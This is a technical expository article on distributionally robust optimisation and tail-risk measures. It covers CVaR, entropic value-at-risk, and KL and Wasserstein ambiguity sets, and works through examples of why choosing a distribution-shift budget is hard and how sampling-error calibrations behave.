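# Choosing how large a distribution shift to plan for: shift budgets and performance tolerances

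## Worst-case loss and tail risk as two views of one quantity

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one in which someone later uses a decision or model. It arises wherever organisations build a model on past records and apply it to new people, places or years. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, cite a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had deployed it when an outside evaluation found that it performed "substantially worse" than its vendor claimed. Namkoong and colleagues also trained two classifiers, one using gradient-boosted trees and the other a random forest, on 2015 data to predict whether a person was using healthcare. The two had almost the same accuracy on fresh data from 2015, so an analyst comparing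 averages that year would have had no reason to prefer either one, but their accuracy differed widely in later years.

Operations researchers developed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which picks the decision that does best under the worst of a set of shifted distributions. Finance researchers developed tail-risk measures, which summarise the worst outcomes of a single distribution. Both compute the same kind of quantity, and both require the analyst to choose in advance a number that sets how large a shift to guard against.

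### The worst-case loss

Let P be the nominal distribution, usually an estimate from the available data, and let R be the loss: a cost, a prediction error, or any other number for which higher is worse. On its own data the model's average loss is E_P[R]. The target environment, where the model will actually run, has a distribution of its own, which nobody knows when the decision falls due. The analyst therefore chooses a measure of distance D and a shift budget r, and puts into an ambiguity set every distribution Q that lies within r of P. The worst-case loss is the highest expected loss over that set:

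W(r) = sup{E_Q[R] : D(Q, P) ≤ r}.

At r = 0, the worst-case loss is the ordinary average E_P[R]. It never falls as r grows, because a larger budget includes every distribution that a smaller one does.

In DRO the loss also depends on a decision x, such as a stock level or the parameters of a classifier, and the task is to find the x with the lowest worst-case loss:

minimise over x: sup{E_Q[R(x)] : D(Q, P) ≤ r}.

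*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Rahimian and Mehrotra, traces the idea of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 looked for the best order quantity for a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The paper credits the name to later work by Delage and Ye, and places DRO between two older methods. Stochastic optimisation takes the distribution as known, which corresponds to an ambiguity set with one member. Robust optimisation assumes only which outcomes are possible, which corresponds to the set of all distributions on those outcomes.

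Scarf's set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. Even when these moments are tightly constrained, the set still includes distributions that look nothing like the data, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. Most later work instead uses a ball of radius r around P. According to Blanchet and colleagues, such a ball covers errors that appear after the decision, either because the sample was too small to represent its source or because the environment changed. Contaminated data are a separate problem because the error comes before the decision and the statistician can try to undo it.

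### Two ways to measure a shift

The number r means nothing until the analyst has fixed D. Two choices dominate.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly Q reweights the outcomes that P allows. It is the average, under Q, of the log ratio of Q's probability to P's: D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)]. Suppose that under P the loss is 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and that Q doubles the probability of the larger loss to 0.2. The divergence is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044. The expected loss rises from 1.4 to 1.8.

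The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn P into Q. In the same example, a tenth of the mass moves from 1 to 5, so the distance is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

If the bad outcome in the example is a loss of 50 instead of 5, the KL divergence stays at 0.044 because the probabilities haven't changed, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 4.9. If instead the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and the bad outcome moves from 5 to 5.5, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite because P gave 5.5 no probability.

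This matters when P is simply the list of observed cases. Blanchet and colleagues describe the worst case under a divergence such as KL as the work of an imagined adversary who reweights the samples on a limited budget. Reweighting cannot raise the average loss above the highest loss in the sample, however large the budget. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball does not have this limit. Namkoong and colleagues use KL and accept the limit because analysts can often model losses as having a long, continuous range, so that P already gives some probability to very bad results.

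### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure ρ assigns a single number to an uncertain loss Y. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any such number should have and called the measures that have them coherent. For losses, as Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, write them, the four axioms are:

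- Translation invariance: ρ(Y + c) = ρ(Y) + c. A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c to the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Y₁ + Y₂) ≤ ρ(Y₁) + ρ(Y₂). Pooling two positions never creates risk that was absent from both.
- Monotonicity: if Y₁ ≤ Y₂ in every outcome, then ρ(Y₁) ≤ ρ(Y₂).
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λY) = λρ(Y) for λ > 0. Doubling the position doubles the risk.

Value-at-risk, long the standard measure in banking, fails the subadditivity axiom. It is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most α. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. At α = 5%, the value-at-risk of either loan is zero, but the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, also criticize value-at-risk because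 it does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. In this example, a loan that loses 10,000 in default would have the same value-at-risk as one that loses 100.

The link to distribution shift is a theorem. A risk measure is coherent exactly when there is some set of distributions for which ρ(Y) is the highest expected loss E_Q[Y] over the set. Artzner and colleagues presented this as the universality of "scenario-based methods". (With infinitely many possible outcomes the theorem also needs a mild continuity condition.)

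It is easy to check that a worst-case expectation is a coherent risk measure. For example, adding c to the loss adds c to its expectation under every Q, and the worst case for a sum cannot exceed the sum of the separate worst cases. The converse relies on convex geometry. Subadditivity and homogeneity together make ρ the upper envelope of a family of linear functions, each a weighted sum of the outcomes. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative and translation invariance makes them add up to one, so they are probabilities. Every coherent risk measure therefore corresponds to an ambiguity set, even if the person using it did not have a shift in mind.

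### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 5%, it is 80 for each loan alone and about 103 for the pair. Pooling the loans therefore gives a lower CVaR than the sum of their separate values, 160, which is consistent with the axiom.

Its ambiguity set has a simple description: all Q whose density relative to P is at most 1/α. Under such a Q no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. To see why this set gives CVaR, let q be the loss that outcomes exceed with probability α, and write (R − q)⁺ for the amount by which R exceeds q, or zero if it does not. For any Q in the set,

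E_Q[R] ≤ q + E_Q[(R − q)⁺] ≤ q + (1/α) E_P[(R − q)⁺].

The first step drops the outcomes below q, which can only raise the total, and the second uses the cap on the density. The right-hand side equals the average of the worst fraction α of losses. One Q in the set attains this average by putting the full density 1/α on losses above q and none on losses below it. If several outcomes tie at exactly q, Q includes only part of them. The largest expected loss over the set therefore equals the tail average.

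Choosing α therefore sets the size of the shift to plan for. At α = 0.1, the analyst guards against any environment in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as before. This includes a target population that looks like any group making up at least a tenth of the original one. At α = 1, no outcome can become more likely, so no shift is possible and CVaR is the plain average.

For an exponential loss with mean 1, the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x). *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives the CVaR of an exponential loss in closed form, which at mean 1 is 1 − ln α. The −ln α term is the threshold q, and the 1 is the average amount by which losses above q exceed it, an average that is the same for any threshold. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 2.30 and CVaR is 3.30, more than three times the mean.

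### The same loss under a KL budget

If the analyst limits the KL divergence and not the density, the worst case changes shape. For any t > 0 and any Q, a classical inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives t·E_Q[R] ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(tR)]. Dividing by t and inserting the budget gives an upper limit on the worst case for each t, and the lowest of these limits is the worst-case loss itself:

W(r) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t)(r + ln E_P[e^(tR)]).

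The worst-case distribution is an exponential tilt of P, unless the budget is large enough to push Q entirely onto the highest possible loss. The tilt multiplies the probability of each loss R by a factor proportional to e^(tR). This factor rises smoothly with the loss and is never zero, whereas CVaR's worst case assigns zero probability to every loss below the threshold.

Tilting the exponential loss yields another exponential with a larger mean. Namkoong and colleagues work out that the cheapest way to raise the mean from 1 to y costs a divergence of y − 1 − ln y. Hence W(r) is the root above 1 of

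W − 1 − ln W = r.

The root is about 1.52 at r = 0.1 (1.516 − 1 − 0.416 = 0.100) and about 3.15 at r = 1 (3.146 − 1 − 1.146 = 1.000). W rises steeply near r = 0, where the left-hand side is close to (W − 1)²/2 and W is therefore roughly 1 + √(2r). A budget of only 0.01 adds about 15% to the expected loss.

A small budget can thus change a decision. Suppose the choice is between the exponential loss, which has mean 1, and a fixed loss of 1.2, which no reweighting can change. The exponential loss is better on average, but its worst-case loss reaches 1.2 at r = 0.018, so DRO selects the fixed loss for any larger budget.

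Tail-risk theory has a counterpart to the KL ball as well, the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*. He started from the Chernoff inequality, which limits the probability of a loss of at least a to e^(−ta)·E_P[e^(tR)] for any t > 0. Setting that limit equal to α, solving for a and taking the lowest answer over t gives

EVaR = inf over t > 0 of (1/t)(−ln α + ln E_P[e^(tR)]).

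This is the formula for W(r) with r = −ln α, so EVaR at tail fraction α is the worst-case loss under a KL budget of −ln α. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler proved the equivalence for losses whose exponential moments E_P[e^(tR)] are finite only for small t. Earlier proofs required the loss to be bounded or these moments to be finite for all t, and the exponential loss meets neither condition.

At the same α, EVaR is at least as large as CVaR. If a distribution's density relative to P is at most 1/α, its KL divergence from P is at most −ln α, so CVaR's ambiguity set lies inside EVaR's. For the exponential loss, the two compare as follows.

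| Tail fraction α | KL budget r = −ln α | CVaR | EVaR, equal to W(r) under KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.905 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| 0.368 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.15 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 4.89 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 5.61 | 7.64 |

The last column can also be calculated with the closed formula that Mishura and colleagues found for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential. The formula uses the Lambert function, the inverse of x·e^x, and also gives 4.89 at α = 0.1.

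The gap between the measures can become infinite when tails are heavier. A Pareto loss, whose tail shrinks as a power of x rather than exponentially, has no finite exponential moments, so its worst-case loss is infinite under any positive KL budget. CVaR stays finite as long as the mean does. A Pareto loss with mean 1 and tail exponent 3 has a CVaR of only 2.15 at α = 0.1 by the formula of Norton and colleagues, lower than that of the exponential. An analyst who plans for a shift of a given size therefore has to choose both the distance measure and the size, since neither can be derived mathematically.

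## Why the size of a future shift is hard to state

After choosing a distance measure, an analyst still has to set the shift budget. Namkoong and colleagues call choosing its value in a principled way a "longstanding open problem", and they consider this choice often the most important modelling decision in evaluating robustness. They have a stake in this view because their own method starts from a tolerated loss instead, but researchers who use budgets describe much the same difficulty. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), Duchi and Namkoong offered heuristics for setting the budget and left a principled understanding of them to future research. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), Li, Mao and colleagues argue that training data alone provide no principled criterion for choosing it.

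Four separate difficulties lie behind these judgements, and some of them are easier to overcome than others.

### Budgets have no common or familiar unit

Suppose again that the loss is exponential with mean 1, and that the analyst wants protection against environments in which the expected loss rises to a given level. The shift budget the analyst should enter depends on how the shift is measured.

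| Expected loss to guard against | KL budget | Wasserstein budget, on the loss itself | Tail fraction α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2.0 | 0.135 |

The KL column comes from the formula y − 1 − ln y, and the tail fractions solve 1 − ln α = y. The Wasserstein budget equals the increase in the mean, because moving probability mass by an average distance of 1 can raise the mean by at most 1, and adding 1 to every loss achieves this. The increase over the original mean doubles between the last two rows. The Wasserstein budget also doubles, but the KL budget nearly triples and the tail fraction is squared.

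Few people have an intuition for how large a shift a given KL radius represents. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, observe that a manager would struggle to relate a radius of 0.01 to product sales, taxi demand or portfolio returns. For a given portfolio problem, they therefore translate the radius into an ordinary limit on the probability of a large loss, chosen to give the same optimal value as the distributionally robust problem. In their illustration, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to requiring that the portfolio have at most a 2% chance of returning less than −13%.

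They also derive an approximation for small KL budgets, in which a budget of r moves the expected result by about √(2r) standard deviations in the worst case. At r = 0.01 that is 0.14 standard deviations. A formula in Namkoong and colleagues implies that the approximation is exact at every budget for a normally distributed loss. For other losses it becomes inaccurate as the budget grows. At r = 2, the expected value of a normal loss rises by two standard deviations, but that of an exponential loss rises by 3.5. An analyst can therefore translate a KL budget into standard deviations, but has to repeat the calculation for each loss distribution, and the result doesn't show how much protection will be needed in the future, only how much the budget provides.

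Another problem with a Wasserstein radius is that it depends on the units of the data. Li and colleagues define the distance through a norm, a rule for measuring how far apart two data points are. If each data point is a patient's age in years and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, a radius of 1 allows average age to rise by one year or average blood pressure to rise by one millimetre. If someone converts the ages to months, the same radius allows an average change of only one month in age but still one millimetre in blood pressure. Multiplying the radius by 12 restores the allowance for age but raises the allowance for blood pressure to 12 millimetres, so no single radius recovers the original set of allowed shifts. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but it also treats one standard deviation of age as being as large a change as one standard deviation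 of blood pressure.

KL divergence avoids this because it compares only probabilities, which stay the same when ages are in months. But it depends on how many variables the analyst includes. If the mean of a normally distributed feature moves by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125. If ten independent features all do so, the divergences add up to 1.25. Suppose the loss depends linearly on just one of the ten. The mean loss has then moved by half a standard deviation, but the ambiguity set needs a budget of 1.25 to include the new distribution of the data, and that budget allows the mean loss to rise by as much as 1.58 standard deviations.

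### Errors in either direction have a cost

If the budget r is too small, the target distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, and the worst-case loss is no longer a guaranteed limit on the loss in the target environment. If r is too large, the analyst prepares for environments that will not occur. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse a DRO decision performs in the target environment than the best decision for that environment. Two of its terms depend on r. One is proportional to the distance between the target and the nearest distribution in the ambiguity set, and it falls to zero once the set includes the target. The other is the amount by which the worst-case loss of the best decision for the source exceeds that decision's ordinary expected loss, and it grows with r.

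An example from the same paper shows both errors. The decision is a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z always equals 1 at the source, so x = 1 has no loss there. Under a Wasserstein budget r, the worst-case loss of x is 1 + x(r − 1). The DRO decision minimizes this loss, so it is x = 1 when r is below 1 and jumps to x = 0 when r is above 1. At x = 0 the loss is 1 for every z, so the data have no influence on the outcome.

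If the analyst plans for r = 1.5 and z turns out to be 1.2, the cautious decision x = 0 loses 1, whereas x = 1 would have lost 0.2. If the analyst plans for r = 0.5 and z turns out to be 2.5, x = 1 loses 1.5, whereas x = 0 would have lost 1. The best decision at z = 2.5 is x = 0.4, which loses nothing, but DRO can select it only at r = 1, where every x ties. A budget limits how far the distribution may move but does not specify the direction.

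A large budget can also produce a bound that is correct but useless. The healthcare classifiers that Namkoong and colleagues trained made errors for about 15% of people. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the CVaR of such a classifier at α = 0.3 is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. At α = 0.15 or below it is 100%, because the future population could in principle consist entirely of people the model misclassifies. Any other classifier with an error rate of at least 15% would get the same score, so the measure can't be used to choose between them.

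*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a similar example from purchasing. Demand lies between 0 and 1, each unit ordered costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 20. At a Wasserstein radius of 1, the ambiguity set includes every distribution on that range, so the DRO solution is to order the maximum quantity, at a cost of 1. An analyst with no data could have made the same decision. If demand never exceeded 0.3, an order of 0.3 would have met all of it at a cost of 0.3.

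Planning for a larger shift also reduces statistical precision. Duchi and Namkoong found that larger ambiguity sets make estimation harder. With CVaR, this is because a larger set means averaging fewer records. Given 1,000 records, an estimate at α = 0.5 averages 500 of them, and an estimate at α = 0.01 averages ten.

Setting a shift budget too large is rarely as harmful as setting it too small, or the reverse. If unmet demand costs twenty times as much as stock, a purchaser has good reason to err towards a large budget, but how large still depends on which shifts are likely.

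### Source data do not contain the future shift

Suppose an analyst has a rule that computes a budget from a sample from P. The target environment could turn out to be identical to P or very different from it, but the sample is the same either way, so the rule gives the same budget. A larger sample does not help, because it only describes P more precisely.

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) write in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* that learning from training data under an arbitrary and unknown shift is in general "hopeless". They state this as a premise and do not prove it, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the shift, nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy in the target environment, even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the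 target inputs.

For example, a medical test might flag every ill patient and half of the healthy ones. At the original clinic half the patients are ill, so the test flags 75% of them, and a doctor who treats every flagged patient as ill is wrong in 25% of cases. At a new clinic the test flags 95%. If illness is more common there and the test works as before (label shift), 90% of patients are ill and the doctor's error rate falls to 5%. If instead the clinic sees more patients of the kind that the test flags, and a flagged patient is still ill two times in three (covariate shift), the error rate rises to about 32%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the doctor needs an assumption or some confirmed diagnoses to tell them apart.

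Learning well in a target environment can require a sample of its inputs, even when we know a fairly tight limit on the shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which no amount of labelled source data can replace that sample, even if no point is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. The ambiguity set of CVaR at α = 1/2 imposes the same limit.

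More source data do help an analyst find a good decision rule once the budget is set. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies rules that choose an action for each case, such as a treatment for each patient, and how close a rule learned from n records comes to the best achievable worst-case reward. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and its upper limit does not depend on the budget. A large sample therefore lets the analyst solve the problem accurately for any budget, but it does not help the analyst choose the budget.

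Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary shift hopeless, but they point out that analysts often know something about the shift they face. In one of their examples, elderly men are overrepresented in a study of heart disease, and the researchers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. In another, analysts can infer from a recession that demand will fall by at least a certain percentage. Each fact limits the average of a feature under the target distribution. Among all distributions that satisfy the limit, Sutter and colleagues select the one with the smallest KL divergence from P.

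The calculation then gives the size of the shift. If demand is roughly exponential with mean 1 and its mean will fall by at least 20%, the selected distribution is an exponential with mean 0.8, at a divergence of 0.8 − 1 − ln 0.8 = 0.023. Their theory assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range, so the exponential is an approximation. They also add a KL ball around the selected distribution, but its radius is meant to cover sampling error rather than the shift.

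The argument for choosing the smallest divergence comes from a theorem about random samples. If we draw many samples from P and keep only those whose averages satisfy the limit, the observations in them approximately follow the selected distribution. This is a good argument when an unusual average arises by chance, but a weaker one for a recession, which changes the process that generates demand. A fall of 50% also satisfies "at least 20%", and its divergence is 0.193, more than eight times that of a 20% fall.

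Sutter and colleagues also prove that their method can represent any shift from P to a distribution Q that assigns zero probability wherever P does. The proof takes the log ratio of Q's probability to P's as the feature and requires that feature's average to equal D(Q‖P). To represent an arbitrary shift this way, the analyst would already have to know the whole shift, including its size. The method's practical value therefore depends on how much the known facts constrain the shift.

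### The budget can decide which system looks better

System A loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. System B always loses 2. A is better on average, with an expected loss of 1.

For any α of at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of A's outcomes includes all of its losses, so A's CVaR is 0.1 × 10/α, or 1/α. B's CVaR is always 2. The analyst therefore prefers A when α is above 1/2 and B when α is between 0.1 and 1/2. For example, A's CVaR is 1.25 at α = 0.8 and 4 at α = 0.25.

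Under a KL budget, the ranking flips at r = 0.044, where A's probability of loss can double to 0.2. A budget of 0.04 favours A and a budget of 0.05 favours B, and it is hard to imagine an argument that next year's shift will be closer to one than to the other. Under a Wasserstein budget on the losses themselves, with no cap on their size, the ranking never changes. The worst case is 1 + r for A and 2 + r for B, because this measure also allows B's supposedly certain loss to rise.

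The same thing happens in more realistic comparisons. Namkoong and colleagues simulated a server that handles three types of job, where the cost of delay grows with the square of the time a job spends in the system. They compared three policies for choosing which job to serve next: a neural network trained on the simulator, a simple formula based on waiting costs and service speed, and first come, first served. The neural network had the lowest average cost under the training conditions, about 2% below the formula. The policies' ranking by CVaR depended on the tail fraction, and their ranking by worst-case loss under a KL budget depended on the size of the budget.

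The ranking of A and B should change with the budget, because B is the better system if A's failures become three times as common. A measure that did not show this would be misleading. To choose between A and B, the analyst only needs to know whether α is above or below 1/2. If one system has the lower worst-case loss at every budget, the analyst does not need to choose a budget. The difficulty is serious when the curves cross within the range of budgets the analyst considers plausible.

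### The budget as a tuning parameter

Many people who train models would consider this overcomplicated. They would treat r like the many other numbers in machine learning that nobody derives from principle, such as the strength of a penalty on complex models. Practitioners choose these numbers by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training.

Some evidence suggests that the exact shift budget can matter little. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents learned to coordinate in a risky game. They were trained with several shift budgets (robustness radii) and then tested after a shift of size 0.4 in how the game moves from one state to the next. Agents trained without robustness earned an average return of 0.037. A training radius of 0.1 raised this to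 0.214 and a radius of 0.2 to 0.254, and further increases brought diminishing gains. Even a radius well below the actual shift gave most of the benefit. The experiment used a single game with three training runs per setting, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers could compare these radii because they had the shifted game to test them in. Tuning requires losses from an environment that has shifted in the way the target will, and these are unavailable when the shift is unseen. Held-out source data cannot replace them. In the earlier choice between the exponential loss with mean 1 and a fixed loss of 1.2, DRO selects the fixed loss for any KL budget above 0.018. The exponential loss averages about 1 on held-out source data, so tuning on that data leads to a budget below 0.018. Collecting more source data only makes that result more certain, even if the exponential option's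 expected loss in the target environment will be 2.

The size of a future shift is easier to state when outcomes arrive regularly and conditions change a little each time. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius at a high quantile of the error in forecasting the next period, with separate penalties to keep it from growing too large and from shrinking towards zero. A radius at the 90% quantile will cover about nine in ten future errors as long as errors follow their past pattern, which can be checked again each period.

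Most datasets contain far fewer shifts than records. In the healthcare example, the surveys from 2015 to 2018 include plenty of people for tuning the classifier, but only three year-to-year changes.

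## Setting the size from sampling error

An analyst can use the data alone to calculate the gap between a sample and the distribution that produced it. If the target environment has the same distribution as the source, this is the only gap, and the analyst can set the radius like the width of a confidence interval, by choosing a confidence level such as 95%. The budget then does not depend on anyone's guess about the future.

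Protection is useful even without a shift. Suppose a firm compares ten decisions, each with a true expected loss of 1, using sample averages whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest average will typically be about 0.85, so a firm that picks that decision expects to lose about 0.85 but loses 1 on average. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) presents DRO as a remedy for this disappointment, which researchers call the optimizer's curse.

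In what follows, P puts probability 1/n on each of n independent records, and P₀ is the source distribution that produced them.

### A ball that contains the source

The most direct approach is to make the ball large enough to contain P₀. The worst-case loss of every decision, including the one DRO selects, is then at least its expected loss under P₀.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do this for the Wasserstein distance. Suppose each record has d variables and extreme values are rare enough. The probability that the distance between P and P₀ is r or more is then at most c₁·exp(−c₂·n·r^max(d,2)), for r up to 1 and any d other than 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of P₀. Setting this limit equal to an acceptable error probability β, such as 0.05, and solving for r gives

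r = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d,2)).

With probability at least 1 − β, the expected loss of the chosen decision is then no higher than its worst-case loss. This guarantee does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

The drawback is that this bound shrinks slowly when there are many variables. With ten variables and 10,000 records, n^(−1/10) is about 0.40 before constants, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many records. A grid of 10,000 points in a ten-dimensional cube has only about 2.5 points along each side, so most of the probability in P₀ is far from any record. The true distance also shrinks this slowly, so a better proof would not improve the rate.

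Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves consider this radius too conservative in practice. The constants are larger than necessary, and the worst-case loss can exceed the true expected loss even when P₀ lies outside the ball. They advise choosing r by resampling the data or by cross-validation.

Those methods can also be hard to apply if the analyst first fits a model that predicts, for example, demand for a new product from web searches. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, centre the ball on the model's prediction for the new case. The radius then has to cover the model's errors as well, and the analyst has no sample of outcomes for that exact case to test a radius on.

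### A ball that contains the right answer

To estimate a parameter, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true parameter θ* is optimal. The ball doesn't have to contain P₀. Their Wasserstein profile function R(θ) is the lowest transport cost of turning the sample into a distribution for which θ is optimal. They set the budget at a chosen quantile of R(θ*), such as the 95th percentile.

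The simplest case is estimating a mean. Changing a mean takes a Wasserstein distance equal to the change, as in the earlier table of budgets, so the radius must be at least the error of the sample mean. In large samples, this error is below 1.96σ/√n about 95% of the time, where σ is the standard deviation of a record. Using this bound as the radius gives about 0.02 for σ = 1 and n = 10,000.

More variables make the constant larger but leave the exponent at −1/2. If there are ten independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% radius at n = 10,000 is about 0.043. P₀ itself lies far outside this ball, but the ball only has to allow for errors in ten averages, which are much easier to estimate than a whole ten-dimensional distribution. Before constants, the two approaches give 0.01 and 0.40. (For linear regression, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy measure cost by squared distance.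 Their budget is then of order 1/n, and its square root is the radius.)

The smaller ball has a weaker guarantee. Its confidence level applies to θ* and holds only approximately, in large samples. An analyst who changes the loss function must also calculate a new radius, whereas a ball that contains P₀ works for every loss function.

### The radius as a penalty

Regularisation is a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the model's training error. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy show that several common forms of regularisation are DRO problems in which the radius sets the strength of the penalty.

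In linear regression, suppose the imagined adversary can move the inputs but not the outcomes. The worst-case mean squared error of a model with coefficients b is then

(√MSE + r‖b‖)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the sample and ‖b‖ is the size of the coefficients. Changing an input changes the prediction by that amount times its coefficient, so the adversary can do more damage to a model with large coefficients. At r = 0.1, a model with a single coefficient of 2 and an MSE of 1 has a worst-case error of 1.44. A model with a coefficient of 0.5 and an MSE of 1.1 has a worst-case error of 1.21, so DRO prefers it even though it fits the sample less well. If the analyst measures the distance between two records by the largest change in any input, ‖b‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the method is the square-root LASSO, an established regression technique.

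Practitioners usually choose the strength of such a penalty by cross-validation. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy instead derive a formula for the square-root LASSO, in which the penalty is proportional to 1/√n and depends only weakly on the number of inputs. At 95% confidence, going from 10 inputs to 1,000 raises the penalty by less than half. On simulated and real data, the formula did about as well as cross-validation without refitting the model for each candidate penalty.

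### KL budgets from empirical likelihood

A KL ball around the sample can never contain a continuous P₀, because P gives probability only to the recorded values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider this a disadvantage of KL. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) and *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) show that it does no harm when the aim is to bound an expected loss. Both use empirical likelihood, which forms a confidence interval from all the averages an analyst can get by slightly reweighting the sample.

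Duchi and colleagues allow any divergence of the form E_P[f(dQ/dP)], where f is convex, smooth near 1 and scaled so that f(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 2. Their budget is ρ/n. For 95% confidence, ρ is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 3.84. The usual KL divergence has f″(1) = 1, so its budget is half as large:

r = 3.84/(2n).

Lam arrives at the same number for the KL divergence with P and Q in the opposite order.

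The chi-squared quantile is explained by the earlier approximation for small KL budgets, which puts the worst-case loss about √(2r) standard deviations above the average. With r = 3.84/(2n), that distance is 1.96/√n standard deviations, so the worst-case loss is approximately the upper end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. An analyst who needs only an upper limit can use ρ = 2.71 instead of 3.84 for the same confidence. This budget also acts as a penalty, in this case on the variance of the loss.

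Lam points out that adding 1.96 standard errors to the average loss of each decision and choosing the lowest total can make the problem much harder to solve. Efficient solvers rely on the loss being convex in the decision. A worst case over convex losses is always convex, but adding a standard deviation can make the objective nonconvex.

Lam also tested how much precision is lost by requiring the ball to contain P₀. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, demand had 5 to 20 possible values, the order was fixed, and each sample had 30 records. Over 1,000 repetitions, balls built to contain P₀ with 95% confidence gave intervals that included the true expected loss at least 99.6% of the time, so the intervals were wider than necessary. With the one-degree-of-freedom budget, coverage was between 94% and 96%. When demand was continuous and the ball could not contain P₀, coverage was 92% with 20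 records and 94.5% with 50.

These figures are for a decision fixed in advance, but DRO chooses its decision after seeing the data. To bound the expected losses of all decisions at once, Lam replaces 3.84 with a larger quantile that depends on how differently the decisions' losses behave. Duchi and colleagues show that 3.84 is still correct for bounding just the lowest achievable expected loss, provided that only one decision achieves it.

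### Radii shrink with more data, but shifts do not

The main objection to all three constructions is that their radii go to zero as data accumulate.

| Records | Wasserstein ball containing P₀, d = 10, before constants | Wasserstein profile method, before constants | KL budget, 3.84/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0000019 |

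This is what an analyst wants if the source never changes. But in the healthcare example, surveying more people in 2015 would shrink every radius in the table without bringing the 2018 population any closer to the 2015 one. The first radius shrinks slowly enough to leave some room for a later shift, but the amount depends on the number of variables, not on how fast the environment changes.

Setting the budget to 3.84/(2n) can lead to the wrong choice, as in the earlier example of an exponential loss with mean 1 and a fixed loss of 1.2. If the mean of the exponential loss will be 2 in the target environment, the shift has a KL divergence of 0.307, and the formula gives a budget that large only when there are six records or fewer. DRO selects the fixed loss, which is the better choice here, at any budget above 0.018. With 100 records the budget is 0.019, so an analyst whose sample closely matches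 the source makes the right choice. With 10,000 records the budget is well below 0.018, so the analyst chooses the exponential loss and can expect to lose 2 instead of 1.2.

Some changes over time do count as sampling error. Duchi and colleagues extend their results to records that depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough and the process has a stable long-run distribution. If each day's loss has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, 0.81 with the day before that, and so on, their result implies a budget 19 times as large as for independent records. This larger budget covers good and bad spells like those already in the data, but not a lasting change, and it still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

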